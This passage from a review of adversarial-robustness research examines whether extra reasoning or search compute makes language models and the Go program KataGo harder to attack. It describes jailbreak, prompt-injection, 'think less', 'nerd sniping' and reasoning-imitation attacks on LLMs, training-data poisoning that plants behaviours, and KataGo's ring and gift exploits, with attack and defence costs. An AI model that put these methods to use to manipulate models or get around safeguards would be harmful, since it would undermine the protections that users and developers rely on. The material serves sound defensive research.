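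A second attack used another language model, which had up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure. It also succeeded less often when the victim reasoned more, but this result is harder to interpret because the plots appear to add up the victim's reasoning over all attempts. If so, an attack that succeeded early would count as one with little reasoning, whatever the effort setting, and the trend would look stronger than it is.

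Longer reasoning also helped in a more realistic setting, where the model answered a factual question by reading a web page that contained planted instructions to output a certain word. The attack success rate fell to zero in most versions of this test. In another test, which applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 harmful requests, the model's worst answers became safer almost steadily as its reasoning effort rose.

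Ordinary users could not carry out the most powerful attack, in which Zaremba and colleagues used the model's gradients to set some of its input vectors directly, without having to use real words. More reasoning helped the model in nearly all the tasks, but an attacker who controlled enough of these vectors still did well at every level of reasoning they tried.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five effort levels, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts for each success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference between the three middle levels. Prompts that had worked at other levels succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Extra reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts skilled testers needed, which is useful but far from enough to stop them.

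### Where longer reasoning did not help o1

The main exception involved rules that are open to interpretation. When the attacking language model could freely rewrite a harmful request, it succeeded at every effort level within a few attempts. It often removed any sign of bad intent, leaving a question about a subject with both harmless and harmful uses. The victim answered, and an automatic grader counted this as a successful attack because the answer was relevant to the original request.

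Zaremba and colleagues blame these failures on a mismatch between the grader and the model's rules, not a lack of robustness. Their example supports this, because the model described how people had plagiarised academic work in the past, which few would call dangerous. But an attacker who gets useful information benefits whether the rule or the reasoning was at fault. Their explanation also makes the broader claim that longer reasoning protects models hard to test, because almost any failure on a realistic request could be blamed on a vague rule. The experiments support only the narrower claim that longer reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule.

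Attackers can also target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues describe a "think less" attack, which gets the model to cut its reasoning short. It worked well against o1-mini and less well against o1-preview. Developers can watch for suspiciously short reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues also describe the opposite attack, which they call "nerd sniping" and which draws the model into long, useless reasoning.

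The researchers found that at all but the lowest effort level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. A confusing input could produce both long reasoning and failure, so this doesn't prove that the long reasoning caused the failures. Still, an unusually long chain of thought is not a sign of safety, even though a higher effort setting helps on average.

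### When the attacker can see or influence the reasoning

OpenAI hides o1's reasoning from users. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Tong Wu, Chong Xiang and colleagues (2025) studied robustness when the reasoning is visible, as it is with open models. They tested 12 open reasoning models from the DeepSeek R1, Qwen and Phi families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. To control the length of the reasoning, they cut it off at a set budget, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, and made the model answer at once. If the reasoning was about to end sooner, they added the word "Wait" to make the model continue.

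Judged by their final answers, these smaller models benefited from more reasoning much as o1 had. From the smallest reasoning budget to the largest, QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. It also went from withstanding about 60% of attempts to extract a secret from its prompt to withstanding about 80%. In both tests, the prompt specified how the model should behave. More reasoning made little difference on openly harmful requests, where the model had to judge for itself what was acceptable. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of these requests at every budget.

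However, longer reasoning lowered robustness when Wu and colleagues looked for unsafe content in the reasoning itself. The 14-billion-parameter R1 model avoided such content in about 90% of the prompt injection tests with 100 tokens of reasoning, but in less than 20% with 16,000 tokens. Its robustness against attempts to extract secrets fell by roughly 60%, and robustness on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across the models.

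Their explanation is that every additional token is another chance to write something unsafe. If each token carries a risk of at least p, whatever came before it, then

chance of unsafe content in L tokens ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token carries a risk of one in 10,000, the formula gives a total risk of about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. This is probably too high, because once a model has settled on a refusal, the remaining tokens may carry almost no risk. Still, extending a transcript can't reduce the amount of unsafe material in it, since the longer version contains everything in the shorter one. The experiments are therefore needed mainly to show how large the effect is.

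How much harm unsafe reasoning does depends on what the attacker wants. If a password or dangerous instructions appear in visible reasoning, the attacker has them even if the final answer leaves them out. In a prompt injection, however, the attacker usually wants the model to do something, so unsafe reasoning followed by a correct answer does little harm.

This changes once a model can use tools while it reasons, because it may then act before it has finished reasoning. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write tool calls into their reasoning. As the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of tests in which Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87%. The tests used no real tools, so this is only a first indication. But hiding the reasoning would not prevent such failures, and hidden reasoning can also leak. In a public contest, participants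 got both o1 models to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

An attacker may also influence the reasoning without seeing it. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) reports that planted text imitating a model's own reasoning succeeded up to 50% of the time in agent tasks where similar ordinary injections never worked.

### Whether a model must already be robust

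Altered images were another exception in OpenAI's experiments. A version of o1 that could read images classified 200 pictures that an attacker had subtly changed to mislead such models. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack's success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest reasoning level shown.

McDonald and colleagues propose an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra compute improves robustness more when the model's training data better reflect the components of the attacked input. A model can apply a defensive rule only if it can interpret the input well enough to follow instructions about it. Models that are already fairly robust should therefore gain the most from more reasoning time.

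In one test, other models described the altered images in words, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified the descriptions with either little or much reasoning. A model without adversarial training described a picture of a coot, a black water bird, as an abstract image of a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" at both reasoning levels. A model with heavy adversarial training described it as a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude found the right answer with more reasoning. Over the whole set, extra reasoning did not improve Claude's accuracy when the descriptions came from the model without adversarial training.

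In the main experiments by McDonald and colleagues, an attacker used gradients to change an image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. The researchers compared three similar models that had received different amounts of adversarial training. These models don't produce long chains of thought, so the researchers added compute crudely, by putting up to five copies of a defensive instruction in the prompt. The table gives the average number of steps the attack needed, first without the instruction and then with five copies of it.

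| Adversarial training | Attacker may make small changes | Attacker may make large changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 → 7.0 | 6.2 → 7.4 |
| Light | 18.8 → 27.2 | 6.7 → 9.2 |
| Heavy | Attack failed | 25.4 → 63.2 |

The heavily trained model gained by far the most, as the hypothesis predicts. The lightly trained model gained more when the changes were small, because these were closer to the changes in its training. But most of the heavily trained model's gain came from the first copy of the instruction, which raised the number of steps from 25.4 to 50.8. The other four copies raised it to 63.2, an increase that could be chance because each figure has a standard error of eight to ten steps. The experiment is therefore better evidence that robust models use a defensive instruction than that they benefit from more compute.

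On the 200 altered pictures, describing the image before answering, rather than answering directly, raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% for the model without adversarial training, from 56.0% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the heavily trained one. Only the last two gains were statistically significant in the researchers' test. But the three gains amount to 13, 19 and 22 pictures, which are too close to establish that robust models benefit more. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained 0.5 and 5 percentage points, so size doesn't seem to make up for the lack of that training.

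The best evidence comes from InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model that can reason at length. Thousands of reasoning tokens significantly improved its accuracy on the altered pictures only after McDonald and colleagues had given the part that processes images some adversarial training. This is close to a controlled comparison, because the rest of the model stayed the same. But robust models don't always gain more from extra reasoning, because some versions of the training made the model so much better from the start that reasoning added little.

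The hypothesis fits some of the Go results. KataGo had trained on very few rings, and in some lost positions even a billion visits didn't save it. A later network that had trained on rings withstood the original adversary with very little search. If the hypothesis carries over to Go, training on rings should also make each additional visit more useful.

However, more search corrected most of the older network's errors in Wang and colleagues' ten ring positions, without any such training. Search can play a strange position forward until the network evaluates it correctly, whereas Claude had no comparable way to correct "a person swimming" to the bird.

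It is also unclear what counts as a component. KataGo had trained on millions of games containing stones, liberties and surrounded groups. If those are the components of a ring position, the hypothesis wrongly predicts that KataGo should handle rings. If the ring itself is the component, the hypothesis correctly predicts that KataGo will struggle, but then one can hardly tell in advance which inputs will be unfamiliar to a model. For images, the researchers could at least measure how much the attacker was allowed to change each picture.

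### Tests from 2026

More recent studies have varied reasoning effort within a single model. Two used GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models. *Safety Paradox* (2026) measured the success of one jailbreak at four effort levels. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models refuse a harmful task that they can only recognise by combining pieces scattered through a long text. Two others used Alibaba's Qwen models. *RedPhys* (2026) tested attacks on models that interpret images of the physical world, and *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) tested attacks that hijack agents through planted instructions.

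| Study | Model and attack | Attack success by reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Paradox* | GPT-OSS-20B, jailbreak | None 98.7%, low 91.2%, medium 6.9%, high 0.2% |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-OSS-120B, harmful task scattered through 64,000 tokens | Low 88%, medium 60%, high 37% |
| *RedPhys* | Qwen3.5-9B, prompt injection | Off 54.6%, medium 66.8%, high 66.5% |
| *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* | Qwen-Flash, simple injection against a banking agent | Off 33.3%, on 66.0% |

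The first result is about as good as one could hope for. Nearly all of the improvement came between the low setting (55 reasoning tokens) and the medium setting (484). But the attack was the same at every setting, so the 0.2% doesn't show how well an attack designed for a model thinking at high effort would work.

Fu and colleagues found a smaller and less complete benefit. Without filler text around the scattered pieces, the 120-billion-parameter model's failure rate fell from 28% at low reasoning effort to 9% at medium, but only to 8% at high. These rates are conservative because an answer counted as unsafe only if it fully served the harmful purpose.

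Fu and colleagues' analysis of the smaller GPT-OSS model's reasoning suggests why effort helps. In 73% of cases at low effort, but only 13% at high effort, the model put the pieces together without recognising that the result was harmful. Cases in which it gave a warning but complied anyway fell less, from 20% to 10%. Extra reasoning seems to help most when the harm is hard to see, though they caution that the transcripts can't establish that better recognition caused the safer behaviour.

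Reasoning made planted instructions more effective against the Qwen models in nearly all the settings the hijacking study tried. Its explanation is that reasoning made the model better at carrying out the attacker's task but not at detecting the attack. That would match the early rise in o1's failures, when the model first had to become able to do what the attacker wanted. More reasoning might then reverse the effect. *RedPhys* can't settle whether it does, because its medium and high settings produced outputs of almost the same length, about 2,000 tokens. The three attacks in that study that altered images barely changed in effectiveness.

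Several Qwen models resisted planted instructions better with more reasoning in Wu and colleagues' tests, so these results don't show that Qwen models in general lack the benefit. The prompts in those tests explicitly directed the model to ignore such instructions, so differences in the prompts may matter as much as differences between the models.

A model's decision to refuse or comply may also be settled too early for more reasoning to change it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open models, including GPT-OSS-20B, on thousands of harmful and harmless requests. A simple classifier, given a model's internal state at the first reasoning token, predicted whether the model would refuse with a balanced accuracy of up to 88%. When a model repeatedly continued from the same first fifth of its reasoning, it mostly reached the same decision.

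Early predictability alone doesn't mean the reasoning is useless, because many requests are clear-cut. In a more informative comparison with reasoning switched off, the usual decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where it changed, three models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both. Ri and colleagues didn't specifically study jailbreaks, though. Disguised or scattered requests give the model more to work out, which may be why the same GPT-OSS model improved so much in the other two studies.

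### Search visits and reasoning tokens compared

A visit and a reasoning token use compute in the same way, since each normally requires one pass through the network. Neither changes the network, so an error in the weights remains however many are added. The analogy between search and reasoning is strongest on this point. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes a language-model example in which an attacker planted flaws by tampering with the training data. One planted behaviour, inserting advertisements, appeared about 80% of the time at every reasoning budget. Another, a false concept, became 12% less effective as the budget rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, then recovered at 4,096 and above. The model seemed to correct the error and then reason its way back to it.

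Each extra visit in Go search adds a position that legal moves can reach, whereas each extra reasoning token adds text that may be false. KataGo may misjudge a position, but the rules guarantee that the position itself is correct. A language model has no such guarantee, and its later reasoning builds on whatever it has already written. Search also keeps a record of the alternatives and returns to neglected moves as visits increase. A language model can write that it is reconsidering, but nothing forces it to explore another answer. Ri and colleagues found that about 74% of the apparent changes of mind in the reasoning came when the eventual decision was already almost certain.

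Arithmetic is the language model task most like Go. A model can recalculate a sum and compare the result with what the attacker wants it to say, and the instruction to ignore the marked block is as clear as a rule of Go. It makes sense that o1's failures approached zero in arithmetic. Deciding whether an answer gives too much help with something harmful takes judgement, and more thinking gives the model no independent way to check that judgement.

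Reasoning tokens are also less dependable than search visits because an attacker can interfere with them more directly. A Go adversary can create a position in which the right move lies deep in the tree, but it can't add false results to the tree or reduce the victim's visits. A language model reasons in the same context that contains the attacker's text, so the attacker can suggest premises, imitate the model's own thoughts or get the model to stop early.

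In another respect, reasoning time may help a language model more than search helps KataGo. KataGo has no written rule about rings, so its search has to find the capture move by move. A language model can recall a general rule, such as not obeying instructions found on a web page, and apply it to an attack it has never seen. *RAPO* (2026) found that a larger share of Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning concerned safety when it refused harmful requests than when a jailbreak succeeded. Going over the rule may lead to a refusal, or a model already inclined to refuse may just write more about safety. Ri and colleagues' results favour the second explanation. They tested several methods meant to make models deliberate about safety, and these mostly made the models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

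## Whether attackers or defenders gain when both spend more compute

The middle view is that capable systems still have blind spots, but attackers need more and more resources to exploit them. Testing this requires measuring the resources each side uses. Go offers a good record of such a contest because KataGo's developer, David Wu, has trained the program against known attacks since 2022, and researchers have attacked the improved networks several times.

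### KataGo's defence and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions with a cyclic attack already under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more kinds of ring. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training. KataGo still plays both sides, but these games begin with a ring already in danger, so the network learns from what happens to the ring.

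According to the project's web page *Early adversarial training*, the defended May 2023 network, playing without search, won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary. But after more training against the defended networks, the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May network searching with 4,096 visits. It still built rings, but at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

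Much the same happened with later networks. A retrained adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the defence had left fewer kinds of ring to exploit. In February 2024 Wu added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training, and the adversary's win rate fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. Another retrained adversary, which built bigger, oblong rings, then won 75% of its games against that network.

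This last adversary took 293 GPU-days of further training, compared with 1,098 against the December network and 1,155 against the May 2023 one, and it was still improving when the researchers stopped. So the defence did not become visibly harder to break. However, these figures exclude the compute used to discover rings. The researchers also think the December adversary learned slowly because of their training schedule and an unlucky choice of ring, so the drop to 293 doesn't mean the later network was weaker.

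The defence also affected how easily a person could copy an attack. Kellin Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce the December adversary's narrow attack against KataGo at 512 visits. With the bigger ring, he beat the same network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

### The gift attack

To encourage a different strategy, Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned the ring strategy. The new adversary learned what they call the gift attack, which won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

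The attack exploits a rule against repetition called positional superko, under which a player may not recreate any earlier arrangement of stones on the board. It goes like this:

1. KataGo has a single stone in a spot where the adversary needs an eye. For no good reason, it adds a second stone, leaving the pair with one liberty.
2. The adversary fills that liberty and captures both stones.
3. KataGo would like to take back the capturing stone, but this would recreate the arrangement from before its gift. The rule forbids it, so KataGo has to play elsewhere.
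4. The adversary completes its second eye, and a group that was as good as dead is now alive.

The web page *Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when doing so was still harmless. Giving away stones at move 344 revived one of the adversary's groups, and doing it again at move 366 decided the game. KataGo had trained under the superko rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. Even without the rule, giving the stones away would have gained nothing.

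Disaster follows the gift within a few moves, so deeper search usually prevents it, and the attack's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine could copy the attack only when KataGo played without search. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge these positions, which suggests that training on rings did not cause the problem. After he added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the same adversary lost all 200 test games. But the attack shows that fixing every error KataGo makes about rings would still leave other blind spots.

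### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A defender can generate attacks instead of waiting for others to find them. Tseng and colleagues tried this with iterated adversarial training, starting from the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim on games it played against a frozen copy of the latest adversary (18%) and against itself (the rest). They then trained the adversary against the improved victim. This method needs no hand-made positions and devotes a much larger share of training to attacks than KataGo's own training does.

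Each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained on. It also still resisted the earlier adversaries, whose games remained in its training data. But it rarely won every game, even though its opponent was a weak player using one trick.

The next adversary then found a variation that worked. All nine used rings. The second put a very large group inside the ring, while the fourth to sixth let the victim invade their territory and form the ring there. The ninth used a small, diamond-shaped group. A person can beat all of these attacks in the same way, but the victims' defences carried over poorly from one variation to another. The ninth adversary still won 59% of its games against the last victim at 4,096 visits, and 42% at 65,536.

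The researchers then tested the last victim with two new adversaries that had never played the earlier victims. One began from the early version without rings, found its own cyclic attack and won 81% of its games at 512 visits. The other began from the original cyclic adversary and won 91% after just 211 GPU-days of further training. But at 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5%, and more training had stopped helping.

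This is the best evidence that a defence can make a Go program hard to attack when it searches deeply, but an adversary's stalled training does not prove that the victim is robust. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the victims they had trained on, yet the ninth beat those same victims even at high visit counts. The three earlier adversaries therefore probably failed because of bad luck or too little training rather than because the victims were more robust.

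### What the attacks cost

Tseng and colleagues compare the compute that went into each adversary with the compute that went into its victim. The table also lists the GPU-days of training each adversary needed beyond those used to train the version it started from.

| Victim | Attack | Share of victim's compute | New GPU-days | Win rate (victim's visits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | Original cyclic | 10% | 2,223 | 97% (4,096) |
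| May 2023 network | Cyclic | 13% | 1,155 | 47% (4,096) |
| December 2023 network | Gift | 6% | about 1,700 | 91% (512) |
| December 2023 network | Cyclic | 13% | 1,098 | 65% (4,096) |
| May 2024 network | Cyclic | 9% | 293 | 75% (4,096) |
| Last victim of the nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 26% | 1,005 | 59% (4,096) |
| Last victim of the nine rounds | New, from early version | 5% | about 1,240 | 81% (512) |
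| Last victim of the nine rounds | New, from original cyclic adversary | 9% | 211 | 91% (512) |

The 10% figure for the original attack differs from the 14% that Wang and colleagues give because the two teams estimate the victim's training compute differently. Both count 2,223 GPU-days for the adversary, but Wang and colleagues estimated that the 2022 network took 15,881 GPU-days to train, while Tseng and colleagues estimated 21,681. The later estimate relies less on an early period when KataGo used smaller networks that needed less compute. It also accounts for the deeper search in KataGo's later training games, which made each training example take about 1.25 times as much compute.

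The 26% figure for the ninth adversary includes all the compute spent on the original adversary and the nine rounds of attack, or 7,337 GPU-days. The ninth round alone took 1,005 GPU-days, which is under 4% of the victim's total. The 26% figure applies to an attacker who starts from scratch, but one who can download an existing adversary needs compute only for the new training. Against the May 2024 network, the new training took about 0.7% of the victim's compute.

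Attacking KataGo took a total of 2,223 GPU-days for the 2022 network and 3,671 for the May 2024 network, and the later adversary wins less often. But the compute used to train KataGo nearly doubled over the same period, so attack compute hardly changed as a share of training compute. Wang and colleagues found that, for each point of win rate, the adversary needed more compute against the defended network than against the undefended one. They think it plausible that, with much more adversarial training, attacks could require too much compute to carry out.

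These figures don't measure each network's training-compute robustness, because that requires comparing attacks that reach the same win rate at the same number of visits. They are also upper limits on the compute an attack needs, since a better method might find the same weakness with less. The vision transformer is an exception to the pattern. Its adversary used more than four times the victim's training compute, including the compute used to train the version it started from, but mainly because the transformer had trained so little.

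### Finding an attack and learning to resist it

Defenders seem better off if we count only the compute needed to respond to an attack. Over the nine rounds, the victims trained for 282 GPU-days and the adversaries for 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the first round, the victim stopped improving after 14 GPU-days, against an adversary that had taken 2,223 GPU-days to create.

Wu's defence also took little compute. Training KataGo from its last undefended network to the May 2024 network took about 18,400 GPU-days. If 0.3% of this went into games from attack positions, the defence took about 55 GPU-days, while the attacks on KataGo over the same period took about 4,200.

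The nine rounds also give some sign that attacking became harder, though the trend is uneven. The first two adversaries advanced to victims with 1,024 visits after 238 and 439 GPU-days. The fifth had reached only 32 visits after 862 GPU-days, when the researchers gave up, but the ninth reached 512 in 1,005 GPU-days. The difference is clearer at 4,096 visits, where the original adversary won 97% of its games against the undefended network. The new adversary that started from it won 5% against the last victim, despite using slightly more total compute. But only 211 of its GPU-days went into attacking that victim, so a longer run might have done much better.

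Tseng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the balance favours attackers. A defender can learn to resist an attack with little compute only after someone has found it, and may also have to use compute to find the attack. In their experiment, the first eight rounds of attack and all nine rounds of defence took about 4,400 GPU-days. Training a new adversary to win most games against the defender at 512 visits, a level of search that is already superhuman, then took about 1,240 GPU-days, less than a third as much. At 4,096 visits the defence seems to have worked against this adversary, though not against the ninth one.

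When a victim searches longer, the attacker needs more compute for training, but the increase may not be enough to favor the defender. One new adversary needed slightly more than four times as much compute to progress from a victim with 256 visits to one with 1,024. A defender who makes this change uses four times as much compute on every later move, while the attacker needs the extra compute only once. The attacker may also avoid the extra compute by training against a victim that searches less. The ninth adversary never trained against a victim with more than 512 visits, but it won 42% of its games against one with 65,536.

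### The cost in ordinary strength

Iterated adversarial training made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary Go. When both used 4,096 visits per move, the undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defended network. Tseng and colleagues estimate the difference at 107 Elo points, which leaves the defended program far stronger than any human.

The loss of strength depends on how much of the training is devoted to attacks. In preliminary tests, the network often became much weaker when self-play provided 80% or less of the training data, and it learned to resist the attack more slowly when self-play provided 95% or more, so the researchers settled on about 90% self-play. They also switched off several features of KataGo's usual training, such as handicap games, so the defence may not account for the whole loss.

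KataGo's official networks have continued to get stronger while attack positions made up a few tenths of a percent of their training. This suits KataGo's users, who mostly want help with ordinary games. A perfect player would be both strong and impossible to exploit, but a network's limited capacity and training have to be divided between those two goals.

### The balance for language models

Howe and colleagues measured the balance between attack and defence in language models by working out how much compute the gradient attack needed to succeed on 2% of texts. They did this for their adversarially trained classifiers, at different model sizes and after successive rounds of defence.

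Attack success rose smoothly with compute, whether or not the model had adversarial training. Their fitted curves have the form

p / (1 − p) = c × K^a

where p is the attack success rate, K is the compute the attacker spends, and c and a depend on the model and its defences. At low success rates, p is roughly c × K^a. There is no budget beyond which further spending stops helping the attacker, so a defence can only make each increase in p more expensive.

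Adversarial training was very effective at first. On the spam task, an attack using 0.0001% of the compute originally used to train a Pythia model succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training with 0.001% of that compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

To see whether such gains continue, Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute A needed for 2% success against the compute D spent on adversarial training. Both axes were logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means

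A = k × D^s

where k sets the height of the line. At a slope of 1, doubling the defence forces the attacker to spend twice as much, and success stays at 2% if both double their compute. At a slope of 0.5, four times the defence forces only twice the attack. If the attacker also has four times as much to spend, that is twice what the attack now requires, and success rises above 2%.

On the spam task, the slope was below 1 for every size of Pythia model, and even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training. So for a model of fixed size, the attacker gains when both sides increase their compute by the same factor.

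Larger models had higher lines, so the attacker had to use more compute for any given amount of defence. A developer who enlarges the model and also increases adversarial training moves to a higher line, so the compute needed for an attack can rise faster than the slope of any single line suggests. Howe and colleagues argue that if this continues, large enough models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

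### Whether the trend would continue

Part of the larger models' advantage comes from how compute is counted. Suppose that a model ten times larger needs the same number of examples to defend and the same number of steps to attack. Both sides then use ten times as much compute. At a slope of 0.5, if the defender had instead used ten times as much compute on the smaller model, the attacker would have needed only about three times as much. The larger model's line is therefore higher, even though the ratio of attack to defence compute is the same for both models.

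Defenders gain an advantage only if larger models also need fewer training examples or take more steps to attack. Both were true of the larger Pythia models. In the Qwen2.5 family, however, attacks on models without adversarial training took a similar number of steps at every size, so the increase in attack steps may not be general.

The data are also sparsest for the largest models, which matter most for the prediction. The largest Pythia models went through only five rounds of adversarial training, compared with 60 for the smallest. Training attacks grew from 8 to 64 steps over each model's full set of rounds, so by the fifth round the largest models faced attacks of 64 steps, while the smallest faced attacks of about 13. The compute figures include the extra steps, but the different schedules could still affect the slopes.

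Attack compute and defence compute are also hard to compare. Howe and colleagues count the attacker's compute for a single text, but the defender's for a whole course of adversarial training, which protects the model on every text. An attacker who wants a thousand successes must therefore keep spending compute after the defender has finished. However, the defender's figure leaves out the original training of a larger model, which takes far more compute than adversarial training. A developer who wants the larger model anyway gets its robustness without spending extra compute, but enlarging a model just to make it robust would take a great deal of it.

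The prediction also depends on the kind of attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that a larger model increases the compute an attacker needs far less for ready-made prompts than for a gradient attack, so size alone is a poor defence against attacks that need little compute. They also found that the compute needed to attack a single model varied by up to about five times between kinds of harmful request, so an average can hide the requests that are easiest to get through.

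Both sides' methods will also keep changing. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues (2025), who broke 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time by adapting their attacks to each one. The original tests had used fixed or poorly adapted attacks and reported attack success rates near zero. Retrained adversaries also broke KataGo's defences. A new attack method can reduce the compute an attacker needs at every level of defender compute, and the trend for the old method would not predict that drop.

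### What differs between Go and language models

The results from Go and from classifiers can't be compared directly because the attackers have different levels of access. A Go adversary has only gray-box access, whereas Howe and colleagues' main attack needs the victim's weights. Users of a closed commercial model usually have less access than either attacker.

The attacks also differ in how often they need large amounts of compute. A Go adversary is trained once, after which each new game takes very little compute, and a person may even learn the strategy without using any. The gradient attack has to be run again for every text. Needing 2,000 GPU-days may therefore do little to deter a Go attacker who plans to play many games, while a much smaller amount of compute per text could strongly deter someone attacking a classifier.

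The studies also measure success differently. The Go researchers mostly looked for adversaries that win a large share of games, each of which takes hundreds of moves. Howe and colleagues looked at when an attack changes one answer in 50. A defence might keep an attacker's success rate well below 50% for a long time and still let it reach 2%.

Finally, KataGo was already far better than any human before anyone trained it to resist attacks, and it can search before each move. Howe and colleagues' classifiers do simple tasks that people also do well, and they answer without reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about whether a superhuman system is easier to defend. The Go results are more relevant to that question, but nobody has measured how much compute attackers need in Go across a range of network sizes and amounts of defence compute, so there is no Go slope to compare with the one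 for classifiers.

### Other ways to train a robust system

Since learning to resist a known attack takes little compute, Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to find attacks with less compute. If each attack had taken a tenth of the compute, the budget for their nine rounds would have covered about 60 rounds. One option is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the network's internal activity instead of constructing a complete attack. Howe and colleagues also suggest it for language models and think it could shift the slopes towards the defender. In Go, it would be difficult to ensure that the disturbances resemble those an opponent could cause with legal moves.

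Another option is to train against a population of opponents, as in a method called policy-space response oracles. The program keeps a growing collection of strategies and trains each new one to do well against a mixture of the others. Some strategies might learn to use rings, and later ones would then have to learn to counter them. The obstacle is compute, since finding the cyclic attack took 2,223 GPU-days even with access to the victim's network. Ten such discoveries would take about as much compute as the entire training of the 2022 network.

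Wang and colleagues also point to methods that aim for a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. One such method, counterfactual regret minimisation, repeatedly adjusts a strategy according to how much better each alternative would have done. Programs using it have beaten professional poker players, but it is hard to use in very large games. Related work produced a program for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces whose game tree is 10^175 times larger than that of Go. These results show that the methods can produce strong players, but not that those players are hard to exploit, since KataGo also beats professionals and still loses to adversaries. Testing whether the programs are more robust than KataGo requires training adversaries against them.

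A defender could also keep training the system while it is in use. Both Go teams attacked a fixed victim, so the adversary had as long as it needed to study one set of mistakes. A victim that learned from its losses might adapt within a few GPU-days, much faster than an adversary could find a new attack. But it would still lose the first games, and an attacker might deliberately play games that corrupt its training. This defence suits a Go server, where one loss matters little, better than a system in which a single successful attack does serious harm.
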